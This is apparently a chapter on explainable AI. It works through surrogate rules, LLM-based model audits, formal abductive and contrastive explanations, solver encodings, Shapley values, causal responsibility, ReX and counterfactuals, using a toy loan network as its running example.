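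Higher fidelity usually requires longer explanations. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a surrogate tree with a fidelity of 0.921 and notes that a deeper tree would have higher fidelity but more complex rules. A longer rule set is not always more faithful, though. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods for explaining a network that classifies items by their features and links. On the Cora data set, one method reached 78.6% fidelity with 318 rules and the other reached 90.7% with 77, though even 77 rules is more than most people would read.

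### Language models that write the rules

A language model can now do the analyst's part of this work. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only the predictions of a model of stroke outcomes. They had trained eight such models and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary cut-off. Astra audited each model three times without knowing which ones had flaws.

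Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A conventional script found all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what to look for. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem, and the study does not show how well it would detect a flaw nobody had thought of.

Astra also wrote a surrogate formula for each model. Because the models return a number, Liu and Yang measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. Astra's surrogates averaged 0.976, against 0.959 for an additive formula fitted by conventional means. However, Astra's had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the conventional formula. A doctor can't take in a formula of 128 terms at a glance, though a computer can test it easily.

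Its lists of problems were less reliable. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass the threshold, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. These errors are easy to catch, because anyone who can query the model can run the same check before a person reads the list.

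In *Computation, not weight access*, a companion study on simulated patients, Liu and Yang (2026) hid a relationship in networks of up to 38,401 weights. Astra recovered it in all 12 runs in which it could only query the network, and did no better when it had the weights. It needed the ability to run calculations. Access to a model's internals may help more when the model reads text, because single words make poor conditions for rules. *J-Miner* (2026) builds its rules from variables read out of a fine-tuned language model's layers. On yes/no tasks, the fidelity of its 16-variable scorecards was 6.0 to 29.5 percentage points higher than that of rules based on the surface of the text.

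*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) explains language models that judge whether a text is harmful. A second language model proposes concepts for and against the verdict, LIME picks out the words that influenced the verdict, and a checking step discards any concept those words do not support. For a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft, the result might be "harmful because of the weapon-making request, despite the video game context". The method then merges many such rules into one policy. Across two judges and seven data sets, the policies agreed with the judge on 57% to 98% of texts. The 98% came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a policy of always answering "harmful" would probably do well too.

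Sometimes the explainer has only a log of a system's inputs and outputs. *Trace2ST* (2026) used a language model to rewrite 47 programs for industrial controllers from such logs. Of these, 43 reproduced the log exactly, and the average agreement on new logs was 0.94. In an earlier trial, one rewritten program agreed with new logs only 70% of the time because its timer was set to 1 second instead of 1.5. The log it was written from was consistent with both settings, but an experiment on the controller would have shown which was correct.

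### The case for starting with rules

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks it is a mistake to choose opaque models for such decisions, which call for models people can read from the start. In a passage that Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) quote in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, she points out that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model any more. For example, the three-line list gives the same decisions as the loan network, so the bank could use the list instead of the network.

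Rudin and her colleagues also warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that reasonable-looking explanations lend black boxes authority and give the people who commission models less incentive to look for a readable model that is just as accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she also co-wrote, doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

Whether that is true depends on the data. It was true in the stroke audit, where the logistic regressions, which are essentially weighted sums of the inputs, separated patients with good and bad outcomes at least as well as the neural networks did. On TREPAN's heart-disease data, the best readable tree was 2.7 points less accurate than the network, and finding that tree required the network. Rudin's advice to try a readable model first therefore seems sound, but a readable model may not be good enough. Another option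 is to design a network for exact translation into a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes networks whose units correspond to logical operations. Under certain conditions, a formula represents such a network exactly, and otherwise the error has a known bound.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. In one study the paper cites, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system also highlighted parts of the X-ray. This is evidence that the highlighting is useful, not that it is faithful to the system's reasoning, but usefulness may be what matters to a doctor trying to catch the system's errors. The reply is less convincing for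 loans, because a refused applicant gets her explanation from the lender she may want to challenge, whereas the radiologist and the hospital both want the right diagnosis.

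## Proving which facts are enough for a decision

A refused applicant who distrusts her lender may want proof that the stated reasons were enough. The bank's letter to applicant 100 gave two reasons, her debt and her lack of a guarantor, and the auditor asked whether these guarantee a refusal whatever the applicant's income. They do, because only applicants 000 and 100 match both reasons, and the network refuses each of them. Neither reason is enough alone, because the network approves 110, who has no guarantor, and 001, who does not have low debt.

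Together, the two facts are an abductive explanation, a minimal set of input facts that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take. Let f be the model, x the input to explain, and z any input in the allowed range. A set of inputs S is sufficient if

for every z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

A set of facts is an abductive explanation of a decision if it is enough to guarantee that decision and dropping any one of the facts makes it insufficient. An anchor is a looser version because it relies on random samples rather than a proof.

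A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs C whose values can change so that the decision changes:

there is a z such that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

Applicant 100 has two of these, {low debt} and {guarantor}, since gaining either would get her the loan. The definition only requires that some change works, so if the model used her debt in euros, the explanation {debt} would mean that some other amount leads to approval, without specifying which.

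### Deleting facts one at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm. It starts from all the facts about the applicant, which together guarantee the decision. It then frees one input at a time and checks whether the remaining fixed facts still guarantee the decision. If they do, the input stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again.

Applicant 111 has a steady income, low debt and a guarantor, and the network approves her. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the inputs:

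| Order | Input to free | Facts still fixed | Applicants to check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Income | Low debt, guarantor | 011, 111 | All approved, so free it |
| | Low debt | Guarantor | 001, 011, 101, 111 | All approved, so free it |
| | Guarantor | None | All eight | Three refused, so keep it |
| Second | Guarantor | Income, low debt | 110, 111 | All approved, so free it |
| | Low debt | Income | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 100 refused, so keep it |
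| | Income | Low debt | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 010 refused, so keep it |

The first order leaves {guarantor} and the second leaves {income, low debt}. Both sets are minimal, because removing any member would break the guarantee. Only {guarantor} is also minimum, meaning that no other explanation has fewer members. One pass through the inputs always produces a minimal set. Fixing more facts can never undo a guarantee, so an input that the algorithm had to keep early is still necessary at the end. Finding a minimum set is harder, as it may require comparing many orders.

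Whoever chooses the order for freeing inputs also influences which explanation the applicant gets. A lender that preferred not to mention guarantors could free that input first and give a correct explanation that omits them. An auditor who suspects this should ask for every abductive explanation.

No single change would get applicant 111 refused. She would be refused if she lost both her income and her guarantor, or if she lost her guarantor and her debt were no longer low. Her contrastive explanations are therefore {income, guarantor} and {low debt, guarantor}.

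A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020) that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. For applicant 111, the contrastive explanations are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, low debt}. Their minimal hitting sets are {guarantor} and {income, low debt}, which are the abductive explanations. The minimal hitting sets of these two are the contrastive explanations again.

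The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. If a set of facts fixes none of the inputs in some contrastive explanation, those inputs are all free to vary, so the decision can change and the set is not sufficient. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, some possible applicant matches all the fixed facts but gets a different decision. The inputs on which the two applicants differ include a contrastive explanation, and the set fixes none of them. So a set is sufficient exactly when it fixes at least one input in every contrastive explanation.

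Analysts can also find a minimum explanation by computing contrastive explanations and taking their smallest hitting set. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this is often faster than searching for the minimum explanation directly.

### Handing the network to a solver

Checking every row is impractical with thirty yes/no inputs and impossible when an input can be any number. Analysts instead translate the network into constraints and use a program called a solver to determine whether any values satisfy them all. A solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handles logical combinations of such equations and inequalities.

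The weighted sums inside a network are already linear, but ReLU is not, because it bends at zero. Let a be the sum that enters a unit, y the unit's output, and l and u known lower and upper bounds on a, with l below zero and u above it. The encoding that Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use adds a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ a

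y ≥ 0

y ≤ a − l(1 − z)

y ≤ u·z

The variable z indicates whether the unit is on. If z is 1, the first and third lines force y to equal a. If z is 0, the second and fourth force y to be 0.

In the loan network, the sum inside h1 lies between −1 and 1, so its constraints are h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − z and h1 ≤ z. The unit h2 needs no switch because x3 is never negative, so h2 equals x3. To test whether having a guarantor is enough for approval, the analyst adds x3 = 1 and the opposite decision, h1 + h2 − 0.5 ≤ 0. These constraints contradict each other because h2 is 1 and h1 can't be negative. The solver therefore finds no solution, which proves that a guarantor is enough. If the analyst fixes only x1 = 1, the solver might return x2 = 0 and x3 = 0. This is applicant 100, a counterexample showing that x1 = 1 alone is not enough for approval.

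Proving that a set of facts is enough can take a lot of computation, because a network with 100 units that could each be on or off has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of settings. Solvers rule out most of these without trying them, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that finding a minimum sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so the shortest explanation can be hard to find even when the model is easy to read. NP-hard means here that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the tree's size. For neural networks, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

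### Rough bounds in place of exact answers

Many checks don't need the solver. Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each unit's value. With the guarantor fixed and the other two inputs free, x1 + x2 − 1 is between −1 and 1, so h1 is between 0 and 1. Since h2 is 1, the score is between 0.5 and 1.5. Every possible score is above zero, so fixing the guarantor is enough to guarantee the decision.

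The ranges can be too wide because the method treats each unit as if it could reach its extreme independently. In an example from Gomes and colleagues, input a lies between 0 and 0.7 and input b between 0.2 and 0.5. One hidden unit computes ReLU(a + b), which is at most 1.2, and another computes ReLU(a − b), which is at most 0.5, so bound propagation puts their sum at up to 1.7. But the first maximum occurs only when b is 0.5 and the second only when b is 0.2, and the sum never exceeds 1.4. Because the ranges are never too narrow, any guarantee proved with them is reliable, but a failure to prove one is inconclusive and the analyst has to call the solver. The ranges still help the solver, because a unit that is certainly on or off no longer needs a switch.

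Gomes and colleagues found that this cut the time to explain 180 digit images by 89% on the largest network tested for that data set, from 3,505 seconds to 376. It was slower on several small networks, where calculating the ranges took longer than the solver would have. For 20 larger digit images and a network with six layers of eight units, the time fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513, or about two minutes an image. The solver accounted for only 0.13 seconds of that, so a faster solver would no longer make much difference.

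Running the checks in parallel would save time too, but facts that can be freed separately can't always be freed together. Starting from all the facts about applicant 111, an analyst can free income alone, because the applicant still has a guarantor, or the guarantor alone, because the applicant still has income and low debt. Freeing both no longer guarantees approval, as applicant 010 shows. Those two inputs form one of applicant 111's contrastive explanations, and an analyst can never safely free all the members of one. Adding facts in parallel is safe, however. For applicant 110, losing either income or low debt leads to refusal, so both belong in every abductive explanation, and two computers could find this out separately.

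### Explanations for images

Image classifiers have too many inputs for exact proofs over every possible picture, so researchers usually consider only pictures close to the original. They fix some pixels and let each of the others change by at most a small amount, ε. A robustness verifier, which checks whether any image within ε of the original gets a different answer, can then be applied with those pixels held fixed. If it proves that the answer stays the same, the fixed pixels are sufficient within that distance.

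Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use this link to free many pixels at once. Their bounds give each pixel a worst-case cost, the most that changing it could help a rival class catch up, and give each rival class a budget, its guaranteed distance behind the correct class. Freeing a group of pixels is safe if their total cost stays within every budget. In an example from the paper, two rival classes have budgets of 10 and 20, and three inputs have these costs:

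| Input | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 3 |

FAME frees the third input first because it uses at most 30% of any budget, the lowest maximum among the inputs. Adding the first input brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding the second as well would bring the total for class 1 to 12, so the second input stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the bounds, which are tighter when fewer pixels are undecided, and tries to free more.

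FAME was compared with VERIX+, a 2024 method that tests pixels in a chosen order with an exact verifier. On one traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, against 338 features and 185 seconds for VERIX+. However, FAME's 7.4-second result comes without proof that the set of features is minimal. Running VERIX+ on it afterwards provides that proof but brings the total to 138 seconds. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger, with 333 features against 313 for VERIX+.

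For handwritten digits, the proven minimal explanations averaged between 114 and 280 of the 784 pixels, depending on the network and the method. Free pixels could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The results therefore show only that these pixels can become very slightly lighter or darker without changing the decision. Changing one from black to white might still matter a great deal.

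These networks were small, and one of the digit classifiers had only two hidden layers of ten units. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, a ResNet (in which some connections skip layers) that classifies 1,024-pixel colour photographs, with an allowed change of 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated rounds freed 476 pixels on average and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The reported average for the full procedure is only 241, although its extra step can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images. By either average, more than half the pixels remained in the explanation.

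### Too long, too cautious or too local

An explanation made up of half a photograph is of little use to a reader, and explanations of ordinary records can also be too large. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical inputs. They found that abductive explanations kept about eight of the 13 on average.

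One remedy is to accept less than certainty. A probabilistic explanation requires the decision to stay the same with a probability of at least δ, say 95%, when the free inputs take random values. It can be much shorter because rare exceptions are allowed. It can also be harder to find, because fixing another fact may now weaken the explanation. Applicant 101 has a steady income and a guarantor but does not have low debt. If coin tosses decide the free inputs, her income alone gives a 75% chance of approval. Adding the fact that she does not have low debt lowers this to 50%. The deletion algorithm relied on added facts never weakening an explanation. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding even a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees.

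Bassan and colleagues' main result is that the global version, in which one set of inputs has to account for the model's decisions on average across all cases, is easier. In the loan network, the guarantor alone does this with a probability of 81%. That is the chance that two applicants get the same decision if the first is drawn at random from the eight rows and the second from the rows with the same guarantor status as the first. Fixing more inputs can never lower this average, so deletion works again. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any model that can be queried quickly, deletion finds a minimal global explanation in polynomial time when the probabilities come from a fixed data set. For neural networks, the corresponding problem for a single decision remains NP-hard. The gap is wider for minimum sets. If the inputs are independent, a simple algorithm finds global explanations whose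 size is within a known factor of the minimum, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee this for single decisions unless P equals NP. These global results help a regulator examining the model as a whole, but they don't help a refused applicant who wants to know about her own case.

Another complaint is that abductive explanations cover impossible cases. The free inputs can take any combination of values, such as an age of 20 with 40 years of work experience, so an explanation may need extra facts to rule these out. Suppose the bank recorded low debt only for people with a steady income. Applicants 010 and 011 would then never occur, and low debt alone would guarantee approval for applicant 110, but the standard definition would still include her income. An analyst who knows such a rule can fix the problem by adding it to the solver's constraints. Usually nobody has written the rules down,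 so the practical alternative is to draw the free values from real data, as some probabilistic explanations do. The guarantee then covers only combinations like those in the data, so an auditor who worries about unusual or manipulated applications may prefer a guarantee that covers every combination.

The last difficulty is that a guarantee may apply to very few other people. If an explanation fixes a patient's cholesterol at 243, its guarantee doesn't cover anyone with 244. *Inflated* explanations replace single values with ranges, such as cholesterol between 230 and 260. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) shows that a version of the hitting-set theorem still holds for them.

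Space explanations go further by allowing formulas that relate several inputs. A space explanation is any formula that guarantees a given decision wherever it is true. For the loan network's yes/no inputs, one such formula is

x1 + x2 + 2·x3 ≥ 2

It is true of all five approved applicants and none of the others. No list of fixed facts could cover all five, because they have no fact in common.

Labbaf and colleagues find these formulas by Craig interpolation. The method starts from two statements that contradict each other, here "the inputs have this patient's values" and "the network gives a different answer". It uses the proof of the contradiction to derive a new statement that follows from the first and still contradicts the second. The new statement is true of this patient and usually of many other possible patients. The method needs a single call to a solver instead of one call per input.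 It averaged 0.04 seconds on the heart-attack network, half the time for an abductive explanation. Some of the formulas closely followed the boundary between high and low risk as age and cholesterol varied together, which a list of separate ranges cannot do.

The formulas contained 51 inequalities on average. Simplifying them as far as possible left between 4 and 6, depending on the type of interpolation, but took 8 to 17 seconds. For digits, the formulas had at least 209 terms, and attempts to simplify them ran out of time. Running time also rose faster with the network's depth than it did for an older abductive method. For now, space explanations seem most useful for shallow networks with a modest number of meaningful inputs, which describes many medical and credit models.

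### The dispute over Shapley values

Proofs of sufficiency also provide a standard for judging attribution scores. An input is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that, by the hitting-set theorem, a relevant input also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. An irrelevant input appears in no explanation of either kind. In 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP method, can give an irrelevant input a higher score than a relevant one.

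For a model with m inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others vary. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in that average when the explainer also fixes input i.

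Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a decision tree with four inputs, each either 0 or 1. The tree returns 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. Otherwise it returns 0. In the case to explain, every input is 0, so the output is 0. The zeros in the last three inputs guarantee that output, whatever the first input is. Yet the irrelevant first input has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while each of the others has −0.120.

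This happens because Shapley values are computed from average outputs. Over all 16 possible inputs, the average output is 3/16. Fixing the first input at 0 doubles the average to 3/8, since all three cases with an output of 1 have a 0 there. This increase counts toward the first input's Shapley value, even though that input has no effect once the other three values are known.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every function of four yes/no inputs except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one in at least one case. This happened in about 10% of the roughly one million cases overall, and an irrelevant input got the highest score in under 0.2% of them.

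The loan network shows a mild form of this. Applicant 101's only abductive explanation is {guarantor}. With all eight rows equally likely and approval counted as 1, the Shapley values are 5/12 for the guarantor, 1/24 for income and −1/12 for debt. These scores correctly rank the guarantor first, but someone reading them might tell the applicant that her debt counted against her, even though it could not have changed the decision as long as she had a guarantor.

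*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that the trouble also occurs in functions whose inputs have more than two values and whose outputs have more than two classes, though some people had suspected that it was peculiar to yes/no functions. None of this shows how often trained models mislead people in this way, since most functions in a complete list of four-input functions are very unlike a credit model. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, reported a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and the SHAP tool's output. But the tool only estimates Shapley values, and Marques-Silva and Huang found little or no correlation between its estimates and the exact values, so the tool's agreement with logic-based explanations in some experiments does not vindicate the theory.

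A reasonable defence of Shapley values is that they were never guaranteed to measure relevance in this sense. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the guarantee is that an input scores zero if changing it never alters the output, whatever the other inputs are. The first input in the four-input tree does alter the output when exactly one of the others is 1, so its positive score is consistent with this guarantee. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the meaning of a zero depends on the choice of v, and that a zero may also arise because positive and negative contributions cancel.

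This defends the formula but not the way people use it. A lender that gives the highest-scoring inputs as its reasons for refusing an applicant is treating the scores as facts about that applicant, and the four-input tree shows that this can be wrong. Checking first whether each high-scoring input is relevant would prevent the error. The critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé now also argue, in *The Explanation Game* (2025), for keeping Shapley values with a new definition of the scores. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), they still call the existing use of Shapley values a prime example of a lack of rigour.

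One repair is to let v(S) be 1 if the facts in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant input then always scores zero, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the four-input tree, the first input gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. For applicant 111, the guarantor is enough alone and gets 2/3, while income and low debt are enough only together and get 1/6 each. But computing each value of v now requires proving whether the facts in S are enough, and the number of sets doubles with each additional input.

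## Asking which inputs caused a decision

The loan network refuses applicant 000, who has no steady income, debt that is not low and no guarantor. Suppose she asks whether a steady job would have helped. Changing only her income in the network's input would not change the decision, because the network also refuses applicant 100. But a steady job might still have helped her, because she might have used her wages to pay off her debts, which would have made her applicant 110.

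People often confuse the question of what in the input caused the output with the question of what in the world would change the input. Querying the model can answer only the first.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how some of them depend on the others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, separate background variables, whose values come from outside the model, from those that the equations determine. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's equation uses the first. An intervention, usually written do(X = x), replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone.

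Suppose that debt depends on income like this:

x2 = max(x1, u)

Here u is a background variable that is 1 if something other than wages, such as an inheritance, keeps the applicant's debt low. Setting x1 to 1 makes x2 equal 1. Setting x2 to 1, as when a relative pays off the debts, does not change x1, because the arrow runs only from income to debt.

The graph is simpler for questions about the model. An arrow runs from each input to the decision, and no arrows connect the inputs, because typing a 1 into the income field does not change the debt field. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) defend the same graph for photographs in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Pixels are correlated because photographs show real objects, but covering some pixels does not change the others.

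### Causes and degrees of responsibility

The obvious test of a cause, whether the outcome would have been different without it, fails when the outcome has more support than it needs. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern use a definition under which something can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after other changes are made. If five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote would have been decisive.

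For yes/no inputs that point straight to an output, the definition in Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, comes to this. An input's value is an actual cause of the decision if there is a set W of other inputs, possibly empty, such that

- changing the inputs in W, or only some of them, leaves the decision as it was
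- changing all the inputs in W and this input as well reverses the decision

W is called a contingency set. The input's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency set)

and an input that is not a cause gets 0. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, and each winning voter in a 6–5 election has 1.

| Applicant | Input | Smallest contingency set | Applicant after all changes | Responsibility |
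|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Steady income | Empty | 010, refused | 1 |
| 110 | Low debt | Empty | 100, refused | 1 |
| 110 | No guarantor | None works | – | 0 |
| 111 | Steady income | Guarantor | 010, refused | 1/2 |
| 111 | Low debt | Guarantor | 100, refused | 1/2 |
| 111 | Guarantor | Income (or low debt) | 010 (or 100), refused | 1/2 |

The words "or only some of them" change the responsibility of income for applicant 101, whom the network approves because of her guarantor. Changing her debt and guarantor gives 110, which the network still approves, and changing her income as well gives 010, which it refuses. Without those words, her income would count as a cause with a responsibility of 1/3. But removing the guarantor alone already makes the network refuse her, so debt and guarantor are not an allowed contingency set, and her income has a responsibility of 0.

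With yes/no inputs, a cause and its smallest contingency set together form a contrastive explanation. Each of applicant 111's three inputs belongs to a contrastive explanation with two members, so all three tie at 1/2. The tied scores don't show that her guarantor alone is enough for approval, whereas the Shapley scores based on sufficiency do.

The analyst also has to decide which inputs may change. Bertossi (2026) notes in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* that this depends on the application. If the bank treats applicant 111's guarantor as fixed, the applicant's income and debt are no longer causes of the approval, because no change to them could reverse it.

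Calculating responsibility exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give a fast method for formulas that use each variable once, such as the loan network's rule, "(income and low debt) or guarantor". The method first counts how many changes would reverse each part of the formula. For applicant 111, one change reverses "income and low debt" and one reverses "guarantor". The method then works back down to the inputs. The guarantor becomes decisive only after "income and low debt" has been reversed, which takes one change, so the guarantor's responsibility is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2.

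A graph with only inputs and an output cannot represent every causal story. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the graph contains only the two throws and the bottle, both throws are causes. Adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle makes Suzy's throw the only cause. An analyst with access to a network's hidden units could add those to the graph and intervene on them too.

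### How ReX finds the responsible pixels

A photograph has too many pixels for anyone to test every combination. ReX, the tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues built, approximates the answer using only the classifier's outputs:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask every combination of rectangles by replacing their pixels with a fixed value, normally 0.
3. Run the classifier on each masked image and note which ones keep the original label.
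4. Score each rectangle by how few rectangles, including it, are enough for the label.
5. Split the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one intact while splitting the other.
6. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same score.
7. Start again from a new random split, 20 times by default, and average the scores.
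8. Rank the pixels by score and add them to a blank image, highest first, until the classifier returns the original label.

ReX's score in step 4 measures sufficiency, whereas the responsibility defined above and shown in the table measures how close an input is to being decisive. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains that a part sufficient on its own scores 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each scores 1/5. For applicant 111, with 0 as the masking value, the guarantor scores 1 and the other two inputs score 1/2 each.

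ReX tests that its final set of pixels produces the label, but a smaller set might too. With a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet photographs, ReX's sets covered 3.3% of the image on average. Chockler and colleagues extracted sets in the same way from other tools' rankings. These covered 4.9% for Grad-CAM (which uses the model's internals), 6.5% for LIME and 67% for a version of SHAP. The comparison favours ReX somewhat, because the other tools were not designed to find small sufficient sets. A more independent test used photographs with an irrelevant patch pasted on. About 97% of the area ReX selected lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME.

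One photograph can contain several sufficient sets. ReX found four separate ones in a picture of a starfish. In a picture of a bus, the rear tyre alone was enough to produce the label, but the front tyre was enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear one.

### What a few sufficient pixels establish

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) extends ReX with three definitions. A set of pixels is sufficient if the label stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking the set changes the label. A complete explanation is a smallest set that is both. For applicant 111, the guarantor alone is sufficient but not necessary, and {guarantor, income} is complete. Keeping only those two facts gives 101, which the network approves, and masking them gives 010, which it refuses.

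Masking a complete explanation also shows how the classifier labels the rest of the image. When the muzzle of a colobus monkey was masked, ResNet50 labelled the picture as a guenon, another monkey, so the model seems to have used the muzzle to tell the two apart. It labelled a picture of a washbasin as a toilet seat after the explanation was masked.

Kelly and Chockler also look for sets that reproduce the classifier's confidence. The sufficient pixels for the washbasin gave the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. Across three models, ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, but matching the original confidence took about 53%, so the smaller sets leave out much of what affected the output.

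Kelly and Chockler prove that a sufficient set is an abductive explanation if it gives the same label whatever values the other pixels take. ReX tests only one set of values, the blank background, which is a much weaker check. In their picture of a ladybug, restoring at most 20 more of the original pixels to a sufficient set changed the label to a newt. The proof methods in the previous section rule out such label changes, but only for small changes to each pixel and mostly for small networks.

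The masking value can affect what counts as an explanation. If an analyst masked the loan network's inputs with 1 instead of 0, an application with every input masked would be the same as applicant 111, whom the network approves. Explaining an approval would then require no facts about the applicant.

This makes it hard to interpret differences between models. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average sufficient area ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNext model to 25% for an Inception model, and different models often relied on different parts of the same picture. For misclassified images, the area was larger by 2.6% of the image. They suggest that the very small areas may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned its training examples too closely.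 But nearly every masked image is unlike anything in the training data, so a small area may instead mean that the model copes well with mostly blank pictures. Repeating the experiment with blurred or randomly filled backgrounds would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### A test with known answers

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues tested the tools on short logical formulas because the exact responsibility of each variable can be calculated, whereas nobody knows the true responsibility of each pixel in a photograph. They generated ten random formulas for each size from three to ten variables and trained a network to reproduce each formula perfectly. They measured how far each tool's scores diverged from the exact responsibilities, with 0 meaning no difference. For ten-variable formulas that could include "not" and "exclusive or", the divergence was 0.072 for B-ReX, a version of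 ReX for tables of data; 0.105 for integrated gradients, which uses the network's internal slopes; and 0.269 for Shapley values.

B-ReX was built to approximate responsibility, and Shapley values measure something else, so its lead over them is not surprising. The study also repeated an earlier test, which used a different definition of relevance and counted how often a tool's top-ranked variables were exactly the relevant ones. B-ReX did best on three of the four formulas. On the fourth, which joined two exclusive-ors with "and", it was right 64% of the time, while two gradient-based tools reached 73% and 77%.

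### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who is refused a loan usually cares more about what would have got her the loan than about degrees of responsibility. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling her this, for example "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." A counterfactual explanation gives the output the model would have produced if some inputs had had specified different values and the others had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is the smallest that produces the desired output.

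To find one, Wachter and colleagues search for an input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f the model and y′ the desired output. The distance d keeps x′ close to x, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their preferred distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much that input varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when the input varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

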